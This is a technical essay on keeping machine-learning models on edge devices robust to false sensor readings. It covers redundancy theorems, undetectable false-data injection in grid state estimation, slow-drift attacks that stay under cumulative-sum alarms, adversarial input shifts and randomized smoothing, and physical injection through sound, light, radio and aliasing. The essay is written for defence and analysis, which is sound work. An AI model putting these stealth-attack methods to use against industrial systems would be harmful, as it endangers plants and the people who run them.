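# Sensor-input robustness as a security requirement for edge devices running machine-learning models

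## How a sensor reading reaches a model, and why network security does not protect it

Sensor-input robustness is the ability of a device to keep giving correct answers, or to stop safely, when its sensor readings are false. It matters for edge devices, which run a machine-learning model next to the sensor or machine rather than in a data centre. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, reports that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as local anomaly detection. The usual security measures for these devices cover firmware, network links and who may log in. Even when all of these measures work, false sensor readings can still make the model give wrong answers.

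A vibration monitor on a pump motor, for example, samples an accelerometer on the bearing housing 10,000 times a second (10 kHz). A microcontroller computes a few features from each batch of samples, such as the overall strength of the vibration and its share in certain frequency bands. A small neural network with 8-bit weights classifies the features as "healthy" or "bearing wear". The monitor then sends the label to the plant network in a signed message.

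The pump monitor is invented, but similar devices have been built. In *BearingNAS*, Garavagno, Ragusa and colleagues (2026) fitted a bearing classifier inside the accelerometer package, where it needs 7 KiB of working memory and distinguishes ten bearing conditions with 99.50% accuracy. Their recordings came from one laboratory rig at one speed, and the experiment included no false readings, so that accuracy does not show how a bad sensor would affect the model.

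### From motion to message

The signal chain converts a physical quantity into a number and then into the features that the model receives. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, divides a modern sensor into a transducer, conditioning circuits (amplifier, filter and analogue-to-digital converter), a communication interface and a power supply. In the pump monitor, a reading goes through these parts as follows.

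When the housing accelerates at 1.25 g (1.25 times the acceleration of gravity), a tiny mass on springs inside the transducer shifts and produces a voltage. At 10 millivolts per g, that voltage is 12.5 millivolts. There is no digital data to encrypt or sign yet. Anything else that moves the mass or disturbs the voltage becomes part of the reading, and the voltage does not indicate its source. *Sensor Security* (2022) attributes this whole class of attack to the transducer's inability to distinguish legitimate inputs from fake ones.

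The amplifier multiplies the voltage by ten, to 125 millivolts. A filter then removes high frequencies, because samples taken at 10 kHz can represent only frequencies below 5 kHz. Any higher frequency that gets through the filter appears in the data as a false lower one. Good shielding and good filters can protect the signal at this stage, but cryptography cannot.

The converter then turns the voltage into a number, and the reading exists as data for the first time. The converter divides the range from −1.6 to +1.6 volts into 65,536 steps of about 49 microvolts each, so 125 millivolts becomes 2,560. If an interfering signal had added 50 millivolts just before the converter, the number would have been 3,584, which also has the right length and is well within the permitted range. Both numbers would pass basic input validation, which checks that received data has an acceptable form, length,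 range and meaning.

A short data bus carries the digitized reading to the microcontroller. Encryption and authentication could protect it there, but simple serial buses have neither built in, and someone with access to the circuit board could substitute other values. Garavagno and colleagues put the model inside the sensor package, which keeps raw readings off the bus but does not protect the stages before the converter. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that sound has disturbed gyroscopes and accelerometers that deliver purely digital output from a single chip.

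The microcontroller collects 2,048 samples, about a fifth of a second or five turns of a motor running at 1,500 revolutions per minute, and reduces them to features. One is the root mean square (RMS), a measure of overall strength:

RMS = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / N)

*Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (Darvishi, 2026) describes the same step in a motion-recognition device, which reduces two seconds of three-axis acceleration to RMS and spectral features before classification. The standard protections help much more at this stage than at earlier ones. Signed firmware lets the device recognise code that the manufacturer did not approve, and secure boot prevents that code from starting, so the device computes the features with the manufacturer's formula. If the model's weights are part of the signed firmware, the same check covers them. The signature on the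 outgoing message lets the plant network reject forgeries, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading the message.

So what does a valid signature prove? Write x for the true acceleration, e for the error that the signal chain added, F for the feature calculation and M for the model. The label is

y = M(F(x + e))

and the monitor signs y. The signature shows that the holder of the right key produced y. With secure boot, the receiver can also be fairly confident that F and M are the approved versions. Nothing in the procedure depends on e. A secure processor will produce a perfectly valid signature for a label that it computed from false readings, and the plant network will accept it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen state the limit more generally: cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital interfaces, but there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself.

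*I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, a workshop paper on mobile devices, presents two designs for making sensor readings trustworthy, partly because some users have a reason to falsify a location or alter a photo. Moving the trusted part closer to the sensor is a sensible defence against an owner who edits the numbers. It does little against an attacker who changes the voltage in front of the converter, since the false number then comes from a genuine sensor with a genuine key. The system therefore also needs to check what the sensor delivers, for instance against a second sensor that works on a different physical principle.

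Edge devices still need ordinary security measures. CISA and its partner agencies say that access control, auditing and encryption apply to systems with AI in them. Without these measures, an attacker could forge the label directly instead of having to interfere with what the sensor measures.

### Fault, noise and deliberate manipulation

The error e can come from a sensor fault, noise or deliberate manipulation. A sensor fault is an unintended error in the readings, such as a slow drift, a constant offset or a value that sticks. Noise is the random variation that every circuit and every factory floor adds to a signal. Deliberate manipulation here mostly means signal injection, in which an attacker adds a false signal to the sensor or its wiring by sound, light, electromagnetic energy or another physical route.

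Once a sensor error reaches the model, its cause may be impossible to recover. Suppose the healthy motor vibrates with an RMS of 0.3 g around an average of zero. A fault that adds a constant 0.4 g to every sample raises the RMS to √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 g. Random noise with an RMS of 0.4 g, unrelated to the vibration, also raises it to about 0.5 g, as does an injected tone of that strength at a frequency the motor does not produce. A bearing that has begun to wear might have the same effect. If RMS were the only feature, the model would receive the same number in all four cases and have to return the same label. Adding features helps, because the constant offset changes the average and the tone stands out in one frequency band. However, an attacker who can shape the signal can also make those features look normal.

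The same ambiguity arises in much larger systems. In industrial control, according to *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), faults and attacks often have similar effects and can mask each other, so methods that look for them separately may misdiagnose or miss a threat. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied energy systems such as solar installations. They note that an anomaly detector shows that something is abnormal but doesn't identify the cause. Methods that infer the cause from physical laws perform poorly with real noise, and classifiers trained on physical measurements have few failures to learn from. The team's method also uses software logs and traces how data moves through the control program. They tested it on five case studies,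 enough to show that the extra information helps but too few to estimate an error rate.

Whether a wrong label comes from a sensor fault or an injected signal matters to a designer, partly because the repairs differ. Replacing a drifting accelerometer fixes the drift, but the new one will pick up an injected signal just as the old one did. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) warns that confusing faults with attacks can lead to corrective action that makes the damage worse.

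The deeper reason is statistical. Faults and noise have frequencies, and a designer can weigh each one by how often it occurs. If condition i occurs with probability pᵢ and causes a loss Lᵢ, the expected loss is

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ

and a rare condition contributes little. An attacker picks the condition. The figure that matters is then

max L(a), over every signal a that the attacker is able to produce,

and the rarity of a in normal operation drops out of the calculation.

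If noise makes the pump monitor mislabel one batch in a million, the monitor errs every two or three days, since it processes about 422,000 batches a day. A designer can require three identical labels in a row before the monitor reports a change. If the errors are independent, the chance that any given three batches all go wrong is one in 10¹⁸, which is negligible in practice. A stuck sensor can defeat this rule because its errors are not independent. An attacker who can reproduce the one-in-a-million condition at will can also defeat it, by causing three bad batches in a row in 0.6 seconds. A security requirement therefore has to state how strong an attacker the component must withstand. The four security levels in the IEC 62443 industrial standards serve this purpose.

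Input integrity is the property that the values a model receives represent the physical quantity within a stated error and delay. Interference that changes the physical quantity itself does not violate this property. *Sensor Security* gives the example of an attacker who switches a building's ventilation on or off, which changes the pressure in a room. The pressure sensor then measures the changed pressure correctly. Somebody who hammers on the pump housing also produces real vibration, and the sensor reads it correctly. The model's label may still be wrong, and the error may have serious consequences for the plant, but a better sensor would not prevent it.

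### Other routes to a wrong label

An attacker can make the pump monitor report "healthy" without touching the sensor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls the training data can poison it. If enough recordings of worn bearings are labelled "healthy", the model learns the mistake before it is installed on the pump. An attacker who controls the model can change its weights, and one who controls the source code can change the program around them. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and modifies the samples it receives in use, which can be done physically by manipulating the sensor input.

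Falsified network traffic is a separate problem, in which the attacker forges or alters messages between devices. Ahsan and colleagues discuss it as false data injection. The pump monitor's signature is meant for this case, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen leave such spoofing out of their survey because cryptography can deal with it. Secure boot blocks weights that somebody altered after the manufacturer signed them, but it does not block a model that was poisoned before signing.

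These categories can overlap. *Tin-Tin* (2025) describes a method for training neural networks on microcontrollers with integer arithmetic. In one of its test cases, the network learns the normal vibration of a motor bearing. When a device learns on site, a false reading during training becomes training data, and the error remains after the false signal stops. Backdoor attacks usually combine two routes, with the attacker planting a response to some pattern during training and later supplying that pattern at the input.

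NIST's taxonomy covers deliberate manipulation well but leaves out failures that occur without an adversary. For example, it does not cover a drifting accelerometer, even though the drift may give the model exactly the same numbers as an attack would.

### Why small devices are easy to mislead

The pump monitor has one accelerometer, so it has no second reading for comparison. It also has little memory or time for checks. In the in-sensor classifier of Garavagno and colleagues, the model uses 7 of the chip's 8 KiB of working memory. One more window of 512 samples at 16 bits each would fill the remaining 1 KiB. A window lasts about 43 milliseconds and the model takes 625 milliseconds to classify it, so a device that ran without pause would examine roughly one window in fifteen.

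Often nobody looks at the raw signal. Garavagno and colleagues count it as an advantage that only the final label has to leave the sensor. This does reduce power use and bus traffic, but it is a disadvantage for input integrity because no engineer or server further along can go back to the waveform. CISA recommends logging both the inputs and outputs of AI components, and training staff to check outputs against other sensors or their own senses. For the pump monitor, a full log at two bytes per sample would take up about 1.7 gigabytes a day, so a designer would more likely keep the features and an occasional stretch of raw signal.

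*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys models on microcontrollers, which have kilobytes of memory and often stand where strangers can reach them. It describes even TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections, as too heavy for such devices, so the pump monitor's signed message is a fairly generous assumption. Small models do not seem to be inherently more fragile. The survey reports that models with reduced numerical precision are about as robust to adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a wrong output) as their full-precision versions. It is still unclear whether defences that clean up the input can run efficiently on so little hardware.

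Research has been slow to address that gap. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on models that run on phones and other edge devices. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addressed them. These counts reflect what researchers published between 2019 and 2025, and are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in a plant.

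### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence covers only part of the long path from a physical disturbance to a damaged pump. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted in 2019 that all publicly known out-of-band attacks, which use signals a sensor was not designed to measure, had taken place in laboratories. Laboratory work can establish that an attack is possible, but not how often such attacks occur. Estimating their frequency requires incident records, which are also incomplete.

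| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Under which assumptions can a system detect or tolerate false readings? | Whether a real plant meets the assumptions |
| Laboratory experiments on sensors | Can a physical signal change this sensor's output, and by how much? | Whether the change would mislead a model in a plant |
| Dataset experiments with faults and noise | How much accuracy does a model lose for a given error? | How common that error is in service |
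| Dataset experiments with chosen readings | How wrong can a worst-case change make the model? | Whether anyone could produce that change physically |
| Trials of defences | What does a check catch, and at what cost in memory, time and false alarms? | How it fares against an attacker who adapts to it |
| Accident and attack records | What has happened outside the laboratory? | Cases that nobody noticed or reported |
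| Text of standards and laws | What must a manufacturer do or document? | Whether compliance makes the readings true |
| Test practice | How do testers decide that a component passes? | Its behaviour under conditions that nobody tested |

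## Theory: when false readings can be detected or tolerated

A device with several sensors can compare their readings. Suppose a plant has three thermometers in one oil tank, and they read 70, 80 and 80 degrees. If at most one of them is wrong, the oil is at 80 degrees, because a true temperature of 70 would make two of them wrong. But if two can be wrong, the oil may be at 70, with an attacker raising the other two readings to 80. The controller receives the same numbers in both situations, so no program can tell them apart.

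### How many sensors it takes

Let p be the number of sensors that measure one quantity, and q the largest number that an attacker can set to any value. If p = 2q, the attacker can make half of the sensors report 80 while the other half correctly report 70. The same readings would appear if 80 were correct and the attacker had set the other half to 70. Having fewer sensors only makes this easier for the attacker, so finding the true value requires

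p ≥ 2q + 1.

A total of 2q + 1 sensors is also enough, because at least q + 1 of them report the true value and at most q can agree on any false one. Tolerating one false sensor therefore takes three sensors, and tolerating two takes five.

Detecting false readings takes fewer sensors than tolerating them. If at most q sensors are false, then among q + 1 sensors at least one reading is genuine, so they cannot all agree on a false value. If two thermometers read 70 and 80, a component can tell that something is wrong but not which one to believe. Detection may be enough if the component has a safe output, such as stopping the pump.

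Real thermometers never agree exactly, so designers often take the median. With 2q + 1 sensors and at most q false ones, at least one genuine reading is at or below the median and at least one is at or above it, so the median's error is no larger than that of the worst genuine sensor. The mean has no such bound. For example, readings of 69.9, 70.1 and 1,000 have a median of 70.1 and a mean of 380.

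All of this depends on knowing q. In *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out that methods that assume most sensors are genuine can perform very poorly when the number of attacked sensors is unknown. Counting sensors can also mislead a designer. Three accelerometers of the same type in one housing may all respond to the same sound, so a single loudspeaker could make q equal to three.

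### Sensors that measure different things

Most plants do not have three copies of every sensor, but they do have sensors for different quantities that are physically related. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out what replaces the 2q + 1 rule in that case. They describe the plant by

x(t+1) = A x(t)
y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

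Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as the position and speed of a cart on a rail. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one time step to the next, and C describes what the sensors measure. The false part e(t) is zero for every sensor the attacker does not control and can take any value for the others. The task is to recover the state from T successive sets of readings.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the controller can correct for attacks on any q sensors if and only if, for every pair of different starting states, more than 2q sensors would each give different readings for the two states at some point during the T steps.

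The proof uses the same ambiguity as the thermometer example. If d shows up on only 2q sensors, those sensors can be split into two groups of q. When the plant is in the second state, an attacker who controls group one can make it report what it would have reported in the first state. When the plant is in the first state, an attacker who controls group two can make it report what it would have reported in the second. Both cases produce the same complete set of readings.

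For example, suppose the cart has three position sensors and two speed sensors. Moving the cart ten metres along the rail does not change its speed, so only the three position sensors register the move. The controller can therefore correct for only one attacked sensor, whereas five thermometers in a tank could tolerate two. An attacker who controls two position sensors can shift both readings by ten metres and outvote the third. The speed estimate is better protected because two successive readings from a position sensor also give the speed.

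The number of correctable sensors is always below p/2, and Fawzi and colleagues showed that almost all pairs of A and C reach the highest whole number below it. This means that matrices filled with random numbers would nearly always reach it. The cart does not, because position has a coefficient of exactly zero in its speed sensors' readings. Engineered systems have many such zeros, so a designer has to check the actual plant.

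According to the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), the state can be uniquely reconstructed with up to s attacked sensors if and only if it can still be determined after removing any 2s sensors. For detection, *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) uses the weaker condition that the plant remains observable after the loss of any k sensors, which rules out undetectable attacks on up to k of them. The cart's controller can therefore detect false readings from two sensors but correct them from only one.

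The calculations take longer as the number of sensors grows. In the worst case, finding how many false sensors can be corrected means testing 2^p subsets of the p sensors, which is 32 for the cart and more than a trillion for a plant with 40 sensors. Recovering the state means finding the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings, which is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose minimising the total size of the disagreements instead of their number. When several sensors measure the same quantity, this gives the median of their readings. This method runs quickly but may correct fewer attacks than the exhaustive search.

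The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. This is reasonable if the attacker has to break into each device, which takes far longer than a few readings. It is less safe for signal injection, where an attacker might redirect a beam within seconds. Fang and colleagues let the set of attacked sensors change at every step.

### False readings that fit the model

Many monitoring systems look for bad data by checking whether the readings fit together. Electricity grids do this on a large scale, and Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a class of false readings that such a check cannot detect. The control centre models its m meter readings z as

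z = Hx + e

where x now holds the n unknown quantities, H describes how each meter depends on them, and e is ordinary meter error. The usual estimate of x is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

in which W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The control centre then computes the residual z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain, and raises an alarm if it is too large.

Now let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c. Substituting z + Hc into the formula gives

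x̂_false = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The attack adds an error of c to the estimate but leaves the residual unchanged. Lowering the alarm threshold does not help, since readings that would have passed without the attack also pass with it, however large c is.

Two pipes that join into a third are a small example of this. The meters read 30, 20 and 50 litres a minute, and the check is that the first two add up to the third. An attacker who adds 5 to the first and third meters produces 35, 20 and 55, which still balance. Changing only one meter would upset the balance, but an attacker who controls any two can falsify both and still pass the check.

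Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns, can always falsify readings without being detected. For the pipes, that is two meters. If a device has only as many readings as unknowns, one meter is enough, because the residual is always zero and the check cannot detect false readings.

An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise often needs far fewer than m − n + 1. In simulations of a standard 300-node test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount using ten meters. When they picked 30% of the meters at random, an undetectable attack existed about 60% of the time on that grid and about 10% of the time on a 118-node grid.

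The attacker has to know H, which depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and change the readings before the control centre uses them. In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain why both are hard. Maintenance and breakdowns change the layout frequently, normally only the control centres have the current one, and many of the meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. The calculation also uses a simplified linear model of power flow, which becomes less accurate on large grids. An attacker using an outdated H would usually leave some trace in the residual.

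Detectors that learn normal behaviour from data have a similar weakness. Fang and colleagues consider systems that track a moving object and flag any sequence of readings unlike those in the training data. An attacker can replace the readings with a normal sequence from a different path. The detector accepts it because that path is possible, and the position error can be as large as the distance between two possible paths. They add a second check that predicts the next reading from earlier trusted ones to test whether the data follow the actual path.

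### Slow drift under a cumulative-sum alarm

Predicting the next reading from earlier ones creates an opening of its own. Plant operators can use a cumulative-sum alarm to catch small errors that persist. In the form that Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, describe, the alarm keeps a running total S:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + |r_k| − b)

The residual r_k is the difference between the reading and the prediction at step k. The allowance b is slightly larger than the average size of a normal residual, so S stays near zero in ordinary operation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold τ.

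Suppose the oil stays at 60 degrees, b = 0.5, and the predictor's output is always the last reading. An attacker raises the reported temperature by 0.5 degrees at every step.

| Step | True temperature | Reported | Predicted | Residual | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

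After 40 steps the reported temperature is wrong by 20 degrees and S has stayed at zero. Each false reading becomes the basis for the next prediction, so the error after k steps is kb, and no choice of τ prevents this growth. The attacker can do slightly better. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) shows that the best attack on this kind of alarm raises S to τ and then keeps each reading exactly b away from the prediction. With τ = 2, the first jump is 2.5 degrees and the total error after 40 steps is 22 degrees.

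The result is very different if the false readings do not enter the prediction, for example when a predictor calculates the oil temperature from the heater's power and the room temperature. Cárdenas and colleagues derive a limit of τ/n + b for an attacker who holds a constant error for n steps, which comes to 0.55 degrees over 40 steps. However, a prediction that never uses the thermometer slowly becomes less accurate as small model errors add up. Designers usually correct it with measurements, which lets false readings back into the prediction.

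The 20-degree example favours the attacker by assuming that they know the predictor and b and can set the reported value exactly. An attacker who can only add a signal to a noisy reading would have to shift it more slowly, because otherwise the noise would push some residuals above 0.5 and S would eventually pass the threshold.

An attack built to stay below the threshold has a detection rate of zero, so the detection rate does not measure how good the alarm is. Urbina and colleagues instead compare how far an undetected attacker can move a reading per unit of time with the average time between false alarms. They also applied this measure in trials on plant equipment. A smaller b slows the attacker but produces more false alarms. Knowing the system's physical limits can help. If the tank cannot warm by more than one degree a minute and the thermometer reports every second, a rise of 20 degrees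 in 40 seconds is impossible. A plausibility check that allows a rise of at most one degree in any minute would stretch the same attack to 20 minutes.

### Why noise tests do not bound attacks on a model

False readings that pass these checks go on to the machine-learning model. Even small ones can matter there, because a model combines many inputs. Take a linear model with 100 inputs that computes the score

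s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

and reports "healthy" when the score is positive. Let every weight be either +0.2 or −0.2, and let an attacker shift each input by at most 0.05. The worst shift raises an input where its weight is negative and lowers it where the weight is positive. Every input then pushes the score down by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the total is 1.0.

If the shifts have the same size but random signs, most of them cancel. The typical change in the score is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, ten times smaller. The gap grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be a factor of 45 for a model that read all 2,048 samples of the pump monitor's batch directly.

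Suppose a healthy pump has a score of 0.6. Random shifts erase this margin only if at least 80 of the 100 signs point the wrong way, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion. A tester who ran a million noisy trials would almost certainly see no failure, but an attacker who chooses every sign would need a shift of only 0.03 per input. The noise test estimates only how often noise causes errors. In a neural network, the gradient of the score at a given input plays the role of the weights for small shifts, and attacks on trained models use it to choose the direction of each shift.

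### A guarantee from added noise

Noise can nevertheless provide a bound on attacks if the device adds it deliberately. In randomized smoothing, the device makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this majority label can withstand. For two classes, the label cannot change as long as the length of the shift, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), is less than

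R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the majority label, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With more than two classes, the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B belong to the most common label and the runner-up.

In the linear model, the weights have a combined length of √(100 × 0.2²) = 2, so noise with σ = 0.25 on each input gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5. The margin of 0.6 is 1.2 standard deviations, so about 88.5% of the noisy copies keep the label "healthy". The formula gives R = 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The attacker's change of 0.03 to each of the 100 inputs has this same length.

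Cohen and colleagues proved that a linear boundary at right angles to the shift is the worst case among all classifiers with the same p, so the guarantee holds for any model, even a large neural network whose decision boundary nobody understands. The ordinary noise test counted failures under small shifts, whereas this method uses much larger noise and converts the share of agreeing copies into a distance. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so a device that classifies each reading once, without the added noise, does not have it.

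Larger noise allows a larger radius but makes the inputs harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly classified for shifts of length up to 0.5, and their model classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. For shifts of length up to 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies the method to a gas-sensor classifier and describes the same trade-off.

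Computing time is a serious obstacle on small devices. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image, which leaves a chance of at most 0.1% that a certificate is wrong. Garavagno and colleagues' in-sensor bearing classifier takes 625 milliseconds per classification, so one such certificate would take it more than 17 hours. A manufacturer could certify recordings on a faster computer, but those certificates would not cover new readings. Finding the majority label without certifying it takes fewer copies. With 100 copies, which would take the bearing classifier about a minute, the ImageNet system returned no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can provoke this result, so the component would also need a safe output for such cases.

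The size limit is a problem for long sensor recordings. A constant offset of 0.4 g on all 2,048 samples of a pump-monitor batch has a length of about 18. Even if every noisy copy received the same label, 100,000 copies could certify a radius of only about four times σ. To cover this offset, σ would have to be about 4.5 g, fifteen times as strong as the healthy motor's vibration. Subtracting the average from each batch would remove this error with very little computation. Length is also a poor measure of timing errors, since a small delay can change every sample in a fast signal. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) extends certification to anomaly detection in time series, using a distance based on time warping, which allows for stretching and shifting in time.

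### Systems that combine several models

A certificate for one model does not guarantee how the whole machine will behave. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) study machines that use different models in different operating states. A self-driving car, for example, might use a lane detector to follow a road and a curb detector to park. Their software, CP-ATK, takes a description of the states and the attacker's chance of forcing each action, and assumes that the machine acts as it normally would if an attempt fails. It then computes which action the attacker should try to force in each state to reach a chosen target state as soon as possible.

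The best attack in one state can depend on weaknesses in another. For example, suppose an attacker wants to stop a pump by feeding its controller false readings. While the pump is running, false readings have a 90% chance of slowing it down and a 50% chance of starting a self-test. Further false readings have a 10% chance of stopping it from the slow state and an 80% chance from the self-test. If each step allows only one attempt, going through the slow state works 9% of the time and going through the self-test 40%, so the attacker should try to start the self-test, even though that first step is less likely to succeed. If the manufacturer then improves the self-test so that the 80% falls to 10%, that route works only 5% of the time, and the attacker should try to slow the pump instead, although the running state hasn't changed.

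Choi and colleagues give a similar example with a car that an attacker wants to stop. A false obstacle in the lane works if the car tends to brake for hazards. If the car tends to overtake, it drives around the obstacle, and the attacker has to simulate a blockage across several lanes. They present the paper as work in progress and did not test the attacks on a physical system. They also assume that the attacker knows all the states and the chances of success, and they leave out attempts that cause some third, unintended action. Still, the result is a good reason for caution about testing each model separately and adding up the scores.

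### Physical reach, cost and wrong process models

The theorems describe attackers by the input values they can change, but a real attacker has to change those values by physical means. The worst shift for the linear model requires 100 separately chosen signs. An attacker who injects a tone controls only its frequency, strength and timing, and the signal chain filters the tone before it reaches the model, so the worst case may be physically impossible. The theorems can also understate the threat, because a strong signal can easily exceed the size limit of a certificate.

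The 2q + 1 rule and the meter counts of Liu and colleagues also do not account for how hard each sensor is to attack, although one may hang on an outside wall and another sit inside a locked substation. Moving the outdoor sensor indoors would not change p or q in the formula, but it might improve security more than adding a third sensor next to it. Nor do they include what extra sensors, memory and computing time cost the defender.

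Finally, the exact results need a correct model of the process. Fawzi and colleagues assume that A and C are known and that genuine readings contain no noise, but real pumps wear and pipes clog. If the process model is wrong by 0.3 degrees at every step, the allowance b has to be at least 0.3 to avoid constant false alarms, and a patient attacker can use all of it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in radio networks, notes that later work by Pajic and colleagues extended the recovery guarantee to noise and modelling errors. The recovered state is then only approximately right, with an error that grows gradually as conditions get worse. The same study warns that a safety guarantee built on that estimate can fail abruptly. If a controller keeps the oil 2 degrees below its limit, the guarantee holds for estimation errors of up to 1.9 degrees but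 not for an error of 2.1 degrees.

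## Laboratory experiments on physical sensors

The theorems assume that an attacker can set a reading to some false value. Laboratory experiments show which false values are physically possible. Researchers expose a real sensor to sound, light or electromagnetic waves and compare its output with the quantity it should measure. Xiao and colleagues sorted the published experiments by their physics and divided the unwanted signals into two classes. An out-of-range signal is of the same physical kind as a component's normal input, but too strong or too high in frequency. A cross-field signal is of a different kind, such as sound that moves the mass inside an accelerometer.

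A single attack often combines cross-field and out-of-range signals. For example, sound enters an accelerometer as a cross-field signal, and the resulting voltage may be out of range for the amplifier or the converter. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe many attacks as chains of five or fewer such steps.

### Signals outside the normal range

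An amplifier cannot output more voltage than its power supply allows, so it flattens anything stronger. Suppose an injected signal would make the output alternate rapidly between +2 and −2 volts, averaging zero. If the amplifier cuts off everything above +1 volt but passes the negative half unchanged, the average becomes −0.5 volts. The filter behind the amplifier removes the rapid changes and leaves the average, which looks like a steady reading. In the pump monitor, where the amplified signal is 100 millivolts per g, it would look like a constant acceleration of −5 g. In *Sensor Security*, Barua and colleagues (2022) point out that when an amplifier is saturated, meaning its output is at its limit, no later stage can recover the exact input.

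Weaker signals can create an offset too, because no amplifier is perfectly linear. Its output contains small terms in the higher powers of the input x:

output = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

If x is a tone V cos(ωt), the squared term is

a₂V² cos²(ωt) = a₂V²/2 + (a₂V²/2) cos(2ωt)

The filter removes the fast part of the signal but lets the constant part through as an offset, an effect engineers call rectification. Doubling the tone's amplitude quadruples the offset. *Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a study of temperature sensors under radio interference, gives the change in current for one common type of transistor as (V/V_T)²/4 of its normal current, where V is the tone's amplitude and V_T is about 25.7 millivolts at room temperature. A tone of 5.1 millivolts therefore shifts the current by about 1%.

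The converter can add a false low frequency, an effect called aliasing, when the filter in front of it lets a high one through. Real filters weaken high frequencies gradually, so part of a strong 9,900 Hz component may reach the pump monitor's converter. A component of frequency f then appears in the data at

f_alias = |f − k f_s|

where f_s is the sampling rate, here 10,000 Hz, and k is the whole number nearest to f/f_s. Here f/f_s is 0.99, so k is 1 and the component appears at |9,900 − 10,000| = 100 Hz.

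The samples themselves show why software cannot undo this. Sample number n of the 9,900 Hz tone is

cos(2π × 9,900 × n/10,000) = cos(2πn − 2π × 100 × n/10,000) = cos(2π × 100 × n/10,000)

because whole turns of 2π make no difference to a cosine. A real 100 Hz vibration would produce exactly the same numbers. The motor turns 25 times a second, so 100 Hz is four times its speed, and a real machine can easily vibrate at such a multiple.

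The effect depends on how much the filter weakens the tone. At full strength, a tone with an RMS of 0.4 g would raise the healthy motor's reading from 0.3 to 0.5 g. If the filter weakened the tone tenfold, the reading would rise only to about 0.303 g.

Because of aliasing, the attacker also has to match the tone to the converter's actual sampling rate. If the converter samples at 10,000 Hz, a tone at exactly that frequency gives the same value in every sample and looks like a constant offset. But if the clock runs a tenth of a percent fast, at 10,010 Hz, the offset becomes a 10 Hz wave, and the alias of a 9,900 Hz tone moves from 100 to about 110 Hz.

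### Sound, light and radio waves

Micro-mechanical accelerometers and gyroscopes contain a mass on springs. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency can shake it while the device stays still, because small pushes at that frequency build up into large movements. Light can warm a thin membrane and make it vibrate, which has produced false sound signals in microphones. It can also free electrons in exposed semiconductor material, which has shifted the output of pressure sensors. Radio waves mostly enter through wires and circuit-board tracks, which act as antennas, especially when their length is close to a quarter of the wavelength.

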